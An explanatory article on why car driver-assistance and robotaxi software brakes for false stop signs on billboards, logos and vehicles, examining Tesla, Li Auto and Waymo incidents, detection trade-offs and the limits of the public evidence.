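# Why cars stop for stop signs on billboards, vehicles and clothing

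## What is a false stop sign, and what does a car do when it sees one?

Many cars read road signs through a camera behind the windscreen, a function called traffic sign recognition. The simplest systems show the driver an icon on the dashboard. Others also slow the car to a stop when the software detects a stop sign, and sometimes that sign is not there to direct traffic. In June 2020, Burger King ran an advertisement in which a Tesla Model 3 slowed down and stopped for a restaurant sign. The advertisement relied on a real weakness in a function that Tesla had begun to release two months earlier, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs*.

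A false positive occurs when the system reports that a stop sign applies to the car when none does. The opposite error is a missed sign, where the system does not report a real stop sign that applies to the car. Unexpected braking, which drivers often call phantom braking, is braking with no real cause on the road. Remedies for false positives tend to cause more missed signs.

### What makes a stop sign binding

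Whether a driver must obey a stop sign depends on who put it up, where it stands and whom it faces. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the rules in its Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). FHWA (2023) defines a traffic control device as a sign, signal or marking whose main purpose is to give road users a regulatory, warning or guidance message. Only a public authority or the official in charge of the road may authorise one, except on roads inside a shopping centre or university, where the private owner may do so. A law, ordinance or regulation must also support every regulatory device. A stop sign on an advertising poster meets none of these conditions, even if it copies the red octagon and lettering exactly.

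FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) also requires a stop sign to stand on the near side of the intersection, on the right-hand side of the approach it governs, and as close to the intersection as practicable. The agency recommends placing it no more than 50 feet from the edge of the crossing road. Where two roads meet at a sharp angle, engineers should turn or shield the sign so that drivers on the other road cannot read it, since even a real stop sign can mislead drivers it doesn't apply to. FHWA forbids stop signs on changeable message signs, so an octagon on an electronic roadside display is never a valid stop sign.

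FHWA counts driving automation systems among the operators that traffic control devices can address. But a stop sign's force comes mostly from its legal authority, position and direction, rather than from what is on its face. A camera image shows the sign's colour, shape and lettering, but it gives only indirect evidence of position and direction, and none of legal authority. FHWA's manual does not apply to parking areas, for example, so a stop sign beside a row of parked cars may have a different legal standing from an identical one at the exit to the street.

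### Four kinds of case

The signs that can cause a false positive differ in what shows they are false. Some are accurate pictures of a stop sign, such as a photograph on a billboard. Others are logos that resemble one, as in the Burger King advertisement. A stop sign may also be attached to a vehicle, for instance as a picture on the back of a truck, or a person may wear one on a shirt or hold one.

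A logo differs from a stop sign in its letters or outline, so software that matches appearance more accurately can reject it. Engineers can train the software on more restaurant signs, or let it answer "unknown" when an object fits none of the types it has learned. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of sign recognition on in-car computers, includes a test of the second approach on a system that knew 41 sign types. The system labeled a green directional board outside that list "unknown" with 91% confidence, but it labeled another unfamiliar directional board "direction" with 50% confidence.

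None of this helps with a faithful picture of a stop sign, because a good photograph matches the learned type as well as the metal original does, and a more accurate classifier will only match it with more confidence. The two differ in scene context, meaning the surroundings that show whether the sign is a real control. A real sign has a pole, a junction and a stop line around it, while a picture appears on a billboard, a truck door or a person's chest.

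Some vehicles and people carry real stop signs, which makes the problem harder. The sign on a school bus's folding arm or a road worker's paddle has legal force only while it is in use. A car that ignored every stop sign on a vehicle or person would no longer brake for pictures on trucks and T-shirts, but it would also drive past school buses with their arms out and past crews at roadworks, where people are likely to be standing in the road.

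### From camera image to brakes

Commercial systems are closed to outsiders, so published research gives the clearest view of the steps. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly complete chain built at the chipmaker Qualcomm.

The car first runs a detector, a neural network that marks objects in a camera image and gives each one a type and a confidence score, a number for how strongly the image matches that type. At 200 metres a traffic sign may fill only 10 by 10 pixels, so the detector has little detail to use. The same network may also classify the sign as "stop", "yield" or another kind, or this may happen in a second network that processes the marked patch in more detail.

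Tracking then links the marks from successive frames into a single object. This removes errors that last only a frame or two, such as a red tail light that briefly looks like an octagon. A stop sign on a billboard stays in view for seconds and grows as the car approaches, much as a real one would, so tracking tends to confirm the error.

The system also needs the distance to the sign to decide where to stop. A single camera image is not enough to determine the distance, because a small sign nearby and a large one farther off can look identical. Lazar and colleagues add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A car with only cameras must estimate it another way, for example from how the image changes as the car moves.

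The car must then determine whether a correctly read sign applies to it in its lane. *SignEye* (2024) points out that earlier methods for reading signs did not connect a sign to the car's position, and uses the lane lines around the car to assign signs to its lane or road. Lazar and colleagues keep only signs that are in or near the drivable area on a map, are within 100 metres (about 3.3 seconds of travel at 108 km/h), and show their front to the car. A classifier then predicts whether the sign's content applies to the car's path. These filters are meant to remove real signs intended for someone else, such as those on a parallel road. A stop sign on a poster beside the kerb, facing traffic, would pass the first three.

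Only then does the car do something, and that may be an icon, a warning sound or the brakes.

### Threshold, precision and recall

A detector gives each possible sign a confidence score. Engineers choose a threshold, and the system discards any detection that scores below it. The threshold affects both precision, which is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall, which is the share of real signs that the system reports.

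Suppose a route has 100 stop signs that apply to the car and 12 look-alikes, of which ten are logos and other red shapes and two are billboards with faithful pictures of stop signs. At a threshold of 0.5, the system reports 98 of the real signs and all 12 look-alikes, so precision is 98 out of 110, or 89%, and recall is 98%. If engineers raise the threshold to 0.9, the system no longer reports the ten logos and red shapes, but it also misses eight more real signs, some faded and some half hidden by branches. Precision rises to 90 out of 92, or 98%, while recall falls to 90%. The car makes ten fewer needless stops but misses ten real signs instead of two. The system still reports both billboards, because a faithful picture of a stop sign scores as high as a real one.

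Measured results show the same trade-off between false positives and missed signs. On a set of deliberately difficult scenes, with signs of all types, Lazar and colleagues' detector alone reached a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.73. Two existing trackers raised precision to 0.70 and 0.72 by filtering out brief false positives, but recall fell to 0.68 and 0.69. The team's own tracker improved both, to 0.71 and 0.74, so gaining precision doesn't always mean losing recall. Their headline result is an "object miss ratio" of 0.49% over 221,068 driving sequences, which is the number of missed signs divided by the number of real ones. False positives don't affect this ratio, so a system that reported a stop sign on every poster could score just as well.

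Engineers have good reason to fear a missed stop sign more than a false one. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model 3 that ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed Stephen Field, who was 82. Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on. This doesn't prove that the car failed to detect the sign, because software can also read a sign correctly and not act on it. Either way, the risk of killing someone pushes designers towards low detection thresholds.

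### Cars that display and cars that act

Sign recognition is now common in cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, searched the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023. They found direct evidence that at least 13 of them use a windscreen camera to read signs. They found no such evidence for Chevrolet and Subaru, though those brands may still have the function. The survey counted brands, so it does not show how many cars on the road have the function, or how many of those read stop signs as well as speed limits.

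If a car only displays the signs it detects, a false positive shows the driver a puzzling icon. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly use spatial memorization, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed its position, so the icon may stay on the screen for a while. They give Tesla as an example of a car that reacts to signs automatically.

Cars that act also differ in who is responsible. Driver assistance warns, brakes or steers while a human driver stays responsible. Tesla's most capable package, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is driver assistance despite its name. It is a "level 2" system on the industry's scale, and InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* says the person in the driver's seat is still the one driving. According to Tesla's *About Self-Driving*, the package attempts to stop at stop signs and negotiate them on its own. Tesla's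 *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that it may not always follow traffic controls and may make sudden, unexpected manoeuvres.

A robotaxi drives itself, with nobody on board responsible for the driving. If a Tesla brakes for a stop sign on a poster, the driver can press the accelerator and carry on. In a robotaxi, the software has to recover from its own mistake, or a remote operator has to help.

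### Tesla's stop-sign function

Teslas went from displaying stop signs to obeying them in a few months. From December 2019, cars with the company's newer computer showed the signs on the central screen. In March 2020 the video channel Out of Spec showed a Model 3 stopping by itself at a red light and said that it did the same at stop signs, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot stopped at a red traffic light and stop sign*. Days later Electrek (2020) published leaked manual text for the feature, Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, and Tesla began releasing it in April. In the release notes, which InsideEVs reproduced, Tesla said the system would be conservative, slowing down often at first and behaving more naturally as the company learned from its fleet.

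More than six years later, Tesla still labels the function a beta. According to Tesla's manual page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, it works with either Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and a distance to the car in front, or Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla removed Autosteer from the standard package under its 2026 pricing, so new cars come with only the cruise control. The function uses the forward cameras and GPS data. When it detects a stop sign, a message appears on the touchscreen, the car slows, and a red line on the display marks where it will stop. If no red line appears, the car does not stop.

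A Tesla also slows at a green traffic light, where the driver can tap the accelerator to let it continue. At a stop sign, the system ignores a tap made before the car has stopped, because the car "is not designed to proceed through a stop sign without stopping." This rule makes sense at a real junction, but when the sign is a false positive, a quick tap will not cancel the stop and the driver has to take over control of the speed.

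Tesla warns in its manual that the function "may inaccurately detect a traffic light or stop sign" and that the car may then slow down unexpectedly. Tesla recommends the latest map data for greater accuracy, but says even the newest maps lack some lights and stop signs, so the function relies heavily on the cameras. This limits how well maps can prevent false detections, because a car that ignored every stop sign missing from its map would run some real ones.

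Tesla lists heavy rain, low sun, sharp curves, hills and a large vehicle blocking the view among the conditions likely to interfere with the function. Nearly all the listed conditions would cause the car to miss a sign. The list doesn't include billboards, logos or printed shirts, though Tesla says it is not exhaustive. It does include temporary stop signs, such as those at construction sites, which the car may or may not stop for.

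## Which billboards and advertisements have made cars brake?

Most of the public evidence about advertisements comes from two Tesla owners who filmed their own cars. In 2020 a Model 3 misidentified the logo on a Burger King restaurant sign and slowed down. In 2021 another Model 3 correctly recognized a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and stopped for it.

### The Burger King sign

The owner's video appeared within weeks of the April 2020 release of Tesla's stop-sign function. Fox News (2020) quotes the driver saying, as he comes over a hill, that the car is going to try to stop for a Burger King sign further down. He then reads out the car's message, "Stopping for traffic control", and remarks that the car still mistakes the sign for a stop sign, "over and over again."

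The driver predicted the braking, so the car had probably braked there on earlier drives, and a momentary glitch is unlikely. The cause is less certain, because Tesla's function also announces traffic lights and road markings and does not rely on the cameras alone. If Tesla's map had wrongly placed a traffic light at the foot of the hill, the car might also have slowed there every time.

According to Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021), the car began to slow on a 40 mph road and then carried on. This fits a camera error better than a map error, because clearer images can correct a camera error as the car gets closer, while a map error would not go away. The car may therefore never have stopped, although Electrek and others wrote that it did.

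The Burger King advertisement contained no picture of a stop sign. HotHardware's *Burger King Hilariously Capitalizes On Tesla's Autopilot Confusing Restaurant Logo* describes the restaurant's sign as circular, and Teslarati (2020) gave its shape as the likely reason for the error. Gizmodo Australia pointed out that the two signs look nothing alike to a person. The same article describes an informal test in which a Mazda's sign recognition displayed a hand-drawn paper sign reading "SLOP" as a stop sign. This was a single trial on a car that only displays signs to the driver, but it suggests that the Mazda's software gave little weight to the lettering. Software that relies mainly on colour and outline could plausibly mistake a restaurant logo for a stop sign too.

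### The "Autopilot Whopper"

Publicis Latvia, an advertising agency in Riga, learned of the fault in May 2020 and built a Burger King promotion around the owner's video. The advertisement told viewers to "Turn on the Autopilot and stop at Burger King", referring to Tesla's driver assistance system. The agency later entered the campaign for a Cannes Lions advertising award, describing the Whopper hamburger as "the first burger officially craved by AI" (Cannes Lions, 2021).

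The promotion ran on 23 June 2020 from 9:00 a.m. to 11:59 p.m. Eastern time, or until the coupons ran out. Under the terms that Gizmodo Australia quotes, customers had to post a picture or video of their "smart car" outside a Burger King restaurant with the hashtags #autopilotwhopper and #freewhopper. The company would send each of them a code for a free Whopper within 24 hours, with a limit of one per account.

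These terms did not require the car to brake by mistake, or even to be a Tesla. HotHardware noted that a photograph of a car in the restaurant's car park was enough. Electrek found that several Tesla owners posted pictures with the hashtags but none recreated the misreading, even though some of Burger King's videos had passed a million views. Owners had no reason to look for the error, so their failure to show it is weak evidence that it was rare. The promotion might have shown how common the error was if the company had asked for proof of it.

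*Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (The Next Web, 2020) criticised the giveaway most sharply, calling it irresponsible. Its writer understood the offer to be for people who could document their Tesla slowing down at a restaurant. A driver doing this alone would have to take their hands off the wheel and use a phone on a public road, which is illegal in most countries, though the writer accepted that a passenger could film instead. The written terms require less than the writer thought. But the advertisement did tell drivers to turn on Autopilot, and the agency describes the giveaway as open to "any smart car owner who has the same problem", so The Next Web's reading was reasonable.

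The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign*, a machine-written entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classes the case as a hazard because there is no evidence that anyone was hurt while trying to win a burger. The monitor uses the label "incident" only for events that caused harm.

The Next Web also hinted that the video might not be genuine, but gave no specific evidence. Electrek noticed that the top of the steering wheel was missing, a rare aftermarket modification that it was surprised to see in an advertisement. Gizmodo Australia thought that someone had also altered the map on the car's screen, probably to remove Tesla's branding and hide the location. Neither oddity suggests that anyone faked the braking. An owner's own car is more likely to have such a wheel than one hired for a commercial. But because the location is hidden, viewers can't tell which restaurant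 the car passed and so can't drive the same road in a newer car. The agency wrote of footage from several drivers, but the press reports describe only this one Model 3.

In its entry for a prize, Publicis estimated from the press coverage that more than 10 million people read or heard about the promotion in its first week. It expected the coverage to have produced at least 100 million impressions worldwide. Publicis also counted the safety debate as a gain, because discussion of autonomous vehicle safety "was always in connection with our brand". *Autopilot Whopper*, Publicis' summary of the campaign, also presents the debate over whether such cars are ready for the road as a result of the campaign, and attributes the stops to a "software bug". Neither Burger King nor Publicis appears to have answered the charge that they had encouraged risky driving.

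### The school-bus billboard

On 14 April 2021, Andy Weedman tweeted a photograph of a road to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI. "My car kept slamming on the brakes in this area with no stop sign," he wrote, adding that he had noticed a billboard there only after a few drives. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* (2021) reproduces the tweet.

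The billboard reminded drivers to stop for school buses. According to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, it showed a stop sign next to a police officer who would have been about 20 feet tall in real life.

The Taiwanese blogger 阿達 (2021) describes in *Tesla 自動駕駛無故自動煞停讓人怕爆* how Weedman found the cause. Weedman couldn't tell whether the software or something about the road was at fault, so he went through the footage of his drives. He saw the billboard, unlit and some way off beside the road, just before a junction with a right turn. He drove back to see whether the car would brake again, this time ready for it and after checking that nobody was behind him. The Model 3 slowed from 35 mph to a complete stop in the middle of the road, and he posted the video.

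This is better evidence than the Burger King video, because Weedman formed an explanation from old footage and then used it to predict correctly what the car would do. But the billboard was there on every drive, so a mistaken map entry for a stop at that junction would have produced the same result. Another drive with the billboard covered, or after a new poster had gone up, would have shown which explanation was right. The press accounts also differ on the software. Jalopnik calls it Autopilot and 阿達 calls it Full Self-Driving, and none of them gives a version number.

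The billboard remains the most likely cause. 阿達 suggests that the junction contributed, because the car may have treated the pictured sign as the control for the turning. If so, a rule to obey stop signs only at junctions would not have helped, because this billboard stood right beside one.

Jalopnik's writer was impressed that the software could recognise a stop sign on an unlit billboard, but criticised it for mistaking the sign for a real one, an error "almost no human would make". Weedman called the billboard an "edge case", meaning a rare situation outside the ones a system usually handles, and expected Tesla to solve such cases with more training. Jalopnik's writer thought this possible but saw a risk that a car trained to ignore stop signs on billboards might also ignore a real one standing in front of a billboard.

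### Later cases, mostly in China

There seem to be no similar reports of a printed billboard with a stop sign between 2022 and 2026. In the other documented case of a stop sign in an advertisement, researchers inserted the sign into a digital display for half a second as an experiment, and a Tesla stopped for it. The later accidents involve pictures of people and vehicles, and the best-documented of them happened to cars from Li Auto, a Chinese manufacturer.

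In May 2023, a Li Auto L7 made an emergency stop on a national road when its driver assistance mistook a picture of the sprinter Su Bingtian on a billboard for a real person. A year later, a Li Auto L9 Pro braked suddenly on a motorway in Hubei province because its software responded to a small Wuling commercial vehicle on an advertisement high above the road. The car behind ran into it, two airbags opened, and the L9's owner had minor injuries to the hand and face. The Chinese newspaper 海峡都市报 reported both cases in *误把广告牌当真车 高速紧急刹车致后车追尾* (2024).

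The police held the L9's owner fully responsible, according to Wu (2024) in *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says*. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* reported that the car was traveling at just under 50 mph and that the owner asked for 20,000 yuan (about $2,750) in compensation.

After Li Auto investigated, a representative said that the system "mistakenly identified an advertisement image as a real vehicle", and the company promised to improve the software. The L9 crash is the best-established case of an advertisement causing a car to brake, because the manufacturer confirmed the driver's explanation. Tesla does not appear to have published anything comparable about the restaurant sign or the school-bus billboard.

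The crash is only indirect evidence about stop signs, though. The L9's software treated the picture as an obstacle and braked to avoid hitting it, whereas a Tesla that stops for a pictured stop sign is following an apparent traffic rule. In both cases, a detector first recognises something in a flat picture, and the rest of the system accepts it as part of the road.

Only the most expensive version of the L9 had lidar. Li Auto's customer service told the Chinese press that the Pro version used cameras and millimetre-wave radar to recognise obstacles. The Autopian's writer was surprised that the error occurred in a model with lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, but the crash does not show whether lidar, which would have measured a flat panel high above the road, could have prevented the braking.

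Nobody has published a count of such errors. An engineer who develops automated driving told 海峡都市报 that misdetections like the L9's are fairly common in driver assistance, and Wu says cars from Xpeng, Nio, Aito and Tesla have had similar accidents. Outside China, DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* repeats a story from The Telegraph about a driverless vehicle that made an emergency stop for life-sized pictures of actors on the side of a bus, in an advertisement for the film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* Nobody was hurt. This second-hand account describes the same error as the L7's.

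### Does newer software still make these mistakes?

The only report that Tesla fixed the Burger King logo problem is from Business Insider, which wrote in 2021 that a later update had solved it. The article did not say which update or how anyone had checked. The claim is plausible because Tesla was changing the function quickly at the time. Within two months of its release, Tesla had begun letting cars follow another vehicle through a green light without the driver's confirmation. Teslarati expected a fix for the logo soon, and Tesla could have made one by adding more restaurant signs to the training data.

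Nobody has reported a fix for the school-bus billboard, and the false-detection warning in Tesla's manual is too general to show whether either case would recur.

No one appears to have published a retest of the restaurant sign or the billboard with newer software. Weedman's original poster may be gone, but any school-bus safety billboard with a stop sign on it would do. A single pass without braking would show very little, because a car that brakes on one pass in five will usually get through one pass without doing so. That car would get through twenty passes in a row only about 1% of the time, so twenty passes without braking would be good evidence that the error had at least become less frequent.

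### What owners' videos can show

Weedman's video shows a production car on a public road coming to a full stop where there was no stop sign. No one had tampered with the sign in the video. One genuine recording like this is enough to prove that such a stop is possible.

The videos don't show how often this happens, because owners post the drives on which something goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 Teslas pass a billboard like Weedman's, and one driver whose car brakes uploads a video. The public sees one case whether ten of the cars braked or all 1,000 did. Neither Tesla owner reported how many times his car had passed the sign without braking, and there is no record of how other cars behaved at the same spot. Each video shows one car running one version of the software, which Tesla replaces several times a year.

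Business Insider describes a Tesla that repeatedly mistook a low, yellow moon for a yellow traffic light on a highway in 2021. Another owner then posted a video of the same thing happening, which rules out a fault in one particular car but doesn't show how common the mistake is. The reports about the restaurant sign and the school-bus billboard have no such confirmation from a second owner.

Official complaint records are much larger but don't fill the gap. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency received 1,182 reports and Tesla received 25,731. NHTSA closed the inquiry in June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything.

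NHTSA's summary does not sort the complaints by what triggered the braking, so it gives no figure for billboards or signs. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, without coming to a complete stop. Weedman's car, by contrast, slowed from 35 mph to zero, as a car should at a stop sign. Most of the complaints probably concern a different fault, so using the total to measure false stop signs would badly overstate the problem.

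The inquiry does show how much publicity affects what owners report. NHTSA found that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of its own inquiry and related news coverage. The number of incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Updates that Tesla released in early 2022 to address the problem may explain much of the fall, but owners may also have stopped reporting a fault they had come to expect. Likewise, a car that stopped for a poster was news in 2021, but a driver who saw it happen today might simply press the accelerator and drive on, so the lack of new videos is only weak evidence that newer cars no longer make the mistake.

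## What happens when the stop sign is on a school bus or a truck?

A car can ignore a stop sign on a billboard, but it must stop for the one on the side of a school bus while children are getting on or off. It can get this wrong by stopping when the bus is merely parked or by driving past when a child is about to cross.

### The folding arm

American school buses carry the sign on an arm that swings out from the left side, towards the traffic. *Standard No. 131; School bus pedestrian safety devices*, the federal rule published online by eCFR, requires a red octagon at least 450 mm (17.7 inches) across, about three-fifths the width of the usual 30-inch roadside sign. It has a white border and the word STOP in white capitals at least 150 mm high. The word is on both faces, so drivers can read it from ahead of the bus and from behind. Some buses have a second arm further back, with a sign whose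 forward face is blank.

The arm must swing out automatically whenever the bus's red signal lamps come on, and stand within five degrees of a right angle to the side of the bus. A switch that sets off a warning sound lets the driver keep the arm folded while the red lamps flash. Bus makers may make the sign conspicuous with reflective material, red lamps that flash 60 to 120 times a minute, or both. If the arm has no lamps, only its position and the lamps on the body of the bus show that the sign is in force.

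Passing a stopped bus with its warning lights on and its arm out is a major traffic violation in all 50 states, according to Futurism's *Straight Bussin*. Unlike at an ordinary stop sign, drivers must stay stopped until the signals end. They don't have to stop for a folded arm on a bus with its warning lights off, whether the bus is moving or parked. Most states let traffic on the other side of a physically divided road keep going, though they differ on what counts as a divider.

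### What the car has to tell apart

The school-bus rule is short enough to write as logic. In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) turned British road rules into statements built from true-or-false conditions, then used them to examine whether three production cars could follow 23 of the rules. In that form, a school-bus rule might tell a car to stop if the bus has stopped, either its red lamps are flashing or its arm is out, and no barrier separates the car from the bus. The hard part is establishing each condition from a moving car, and a mistake about any of them can produce the wrong action.

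| What the car meets | What it should do | Wrong reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped bus, lamps flashing, arm out | Stop and stay stopped | The bus is a parked or broken-down vehicle | Illegal pass |
| The same bus | Stop and stay stopped | The arm is an ordinary stop sign | A brief stop, then an illegal pass |
| Lamps flashing, arm still folded | Stop and stay stopped | The folded arm means the bus is inactive | Illegal pass |
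| Lamps off, arm folded | Carry on with normal care | The folded sign is a real control | Needless stop |
| Active bus beyond a physical divider | Carry on, in most states | The bus is on the same roadway | Needless stop |
| Arm folds after the last child has crossed | Carry on | The sign is still there, because the car has it in memory | Needless wait |

The second row shows that detecting the sign is not enough. A car that recognises the octagon but treats it as an ordinary stop sign will stop, find the way apparently clear and set off again, which is correct at a junction but illegal beside a school bus with its sign out. Spatial memorization works for a sign fixed to a pole, but not for one that can fold away while the car is waiting.

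A school bus's folded stop arm lies flat against the side of the bus, so the sign appears almost edge-on to a car approaching from behind. From 20 metres back and 3 metres to the side, a folded sign 450 mm wide looks only about 67 mm wide, while an extended one keeps nearly its full width. The folded sign appears face-on to a car coming out of a side street or crossing a car park where buses are standing. Needless stops should therefore be most likely where a car approaches the bus from the side.

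How often cars stop needlessly for school buses is unknown, and it can't be determined from official records. Police do not ticket a car for stopping beside a parked bus. Some buses have cameras, but these record vehicles that fail to stop while the stop arm is out. Suppose a car meets 1,000 school buses, 50 of them loading children, and classifies 98% of each group correctly. It would stop needlessly for 19 buses and illegally pass one, and only the illegal pass could lead to a citation. The much larger public record of illegal passes therefore doesn't show that cars make that mistake more often.

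### Waymo's illegal passes

Most of that record concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. A video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus with its stop arm out and lights flashing while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports, according to its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By December, the school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

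When Waymo recalled the software in December 2025, it attributed the problem to how its cars responded to priority vehicles, rather than to a failure to recognise the stop sign. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that were already stopped or stopping for a bus and then moved off too early. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

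According to Waymo, the car interpreted the bus correctly, but a second rule, sensible in itself, overrode the result. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. The explanation comes only from the company, but it gives specific dates and software versions, and Waymo filed it with its regulator.

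Austin's school officials had asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. Waymo refused, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The illegal passes continued, and in mid-January 2026 the district put its total at 24, with the latest two days earlier, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

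The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed that latest pass from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus was picking up pupils just before eight in the morning on an undivided street, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A Waymo with nobody on board, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out.

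The car did the right thing until it asked a person for help and got a wrong answer. It seems to have asked because the software was not sure whether the signals were active, which is the hard part of the table above. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off. Education Week (2026) also found human drivers passing buses alongside Waymos in some security videos, and Waymo looked at human rates of illegal passing before it decided on the recall. A fair comparison between Waymos and human drivers would need the number of active buses each group met as well as the number it passed. Education Week also reported no documented incidents in the Los Angeles school district, where Waymo also operates. That is mildly reassuring, but a district can document only what its cameras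 and drivers catch.

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and began a recall query, a review of whether a recall remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, nearly three-quarters of the company's fleet (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is still open and could lead to a new or wider recall.

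The fact that most of the incidents came after the software fix is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the fix includes as many as nine months of school. If 16 incidents had happened before the fix and 27 after it, the monthly rate would have dropped from eight to three. The real numbers are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates. The later incidents still show that the fault Waymo described in its recall was not the only problem, or that the update did not fully fix it.

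Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. Schools were closed for much of that period, and a pass leads to a citation only if a camera or officer records it, so the claim could be true even if some passes went uncounted.

The published totals also differ because they measure different things, and none of them can be used as a rate. Austin counts violations, while Waymo's 12 were citations that it linked to one software fault. NHTSA's November summary lists eight citations from Austin, and press reports that month still gave the district's older figure of 19 violations, plus six in Atlanta.

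### Tesla and the school bus

The evidence against Tesla comes from a campaign group's tests and one crash. The Dawn Project, founded by the software executive Dan O'Dowd, ran a television advertisement during the 2024 Super Bowl that criticised Full Self-Driving, including its behaviour around school buses. In School Transportation News' *Super Bowl Ad Slams Tesla’s Full-Self Driving Mode Used Around School Buses*, O'Dowd said that in his team's tests the software could not distinguish a school bus with flashing lights from a truck of similar size with its hazard lights on. He said the car sometimes slowed but then went round the bus as it would a broken-down vehicle. He also said that it often hit mannequins standing in for children, and that similar systems from Ford and GM behaved correctly.

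O'Dowd ran for the US Senate on the single issue of opposing Tesla's software, so he is not a neutral tester. Tesla's deputy general counsel had sent him a cease-and-desist letter over an earlier advertisement, arguing that the group had manipulated its video and had run some tests with the software disengaged. A YouTube reviewer pointed out that the system does not work properly when the driver's foot is on the accelerator. In the reviewer's footage, a Tesla slowed for people and cardboard children and steered around them, but never fully stopped. He did not try it at a school bus, so his videos do not test the central claim.

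If O'Dowd is right that the car failed to identify the bus, that alone would explain why it drove on. It would still be unclear why the car didn't stop for the sign on the bus's arm, because Tesla's software had been stopping for octagonal red signs since 2020. The detector may have missed the sign, or the software may have discarded signs attached to vehicles so that it would not brake for pictures on trucks. In the second case, a fix for needless stops would have caused an illegal pass, but a video taken from outside the software cannot show which happened.

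In the March 2023 crash in North Carolina, a Tesla struck a 17-year-old boy who had just got off his school bus. School Transportation News reported that the driver had activated Full Self-Driving. That doesn't establish whether the car detected the bus and its stop arm, or whether the driver could have stopped in time. The crash and the tests also predate many software updates, so they are poor evidence of what a Tesla does beside a school bus today.

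### Stop signs on trucks

A truck can display a stop sign in several ways. A highway department's truck may carry real signs to where a crew will install them. A company may put a picture of one on a rear door as a safety message to drivers behind. At roadworks, a vehicle may carry portable signs that drivers must obey as soon as the crew sets them up. Some ice-cream trucks have a swing-out stop sign much like a school bus's, and whether other drivers must obey it depends on state or local law.

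Signs of this kind pass most of the checks that could rule out a sign on a billboard. A sign carried as cargo matches a roadside sign in everything a camera can measure, including size, reflective surface, colour and lettering. Roadside signs in the United States generally stand five to seven feet above the road, and the rear door of a delivery truck covers that height. A truck parked at the kerb puts its sign just beside the lane, facing approaching traffic, where a road authority might have placed one. Like a poster at the kerb, it would pass the filters for position, distance and direction in Qualcomm's research system. Lidar would not help much either, because it would measure a flat octagon of the right size at a plausible distance.

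Scene context still shows that this is not a roadside sign, because it is fixed to a large vehicle instead of a pole. If the truck is moving, the sign moves too, which no roadside sign does. A parked truck doesn't provide that clue, and if it is parked just before a junction, where a real stop sign would stand, the truck itself is almost the only clue left.

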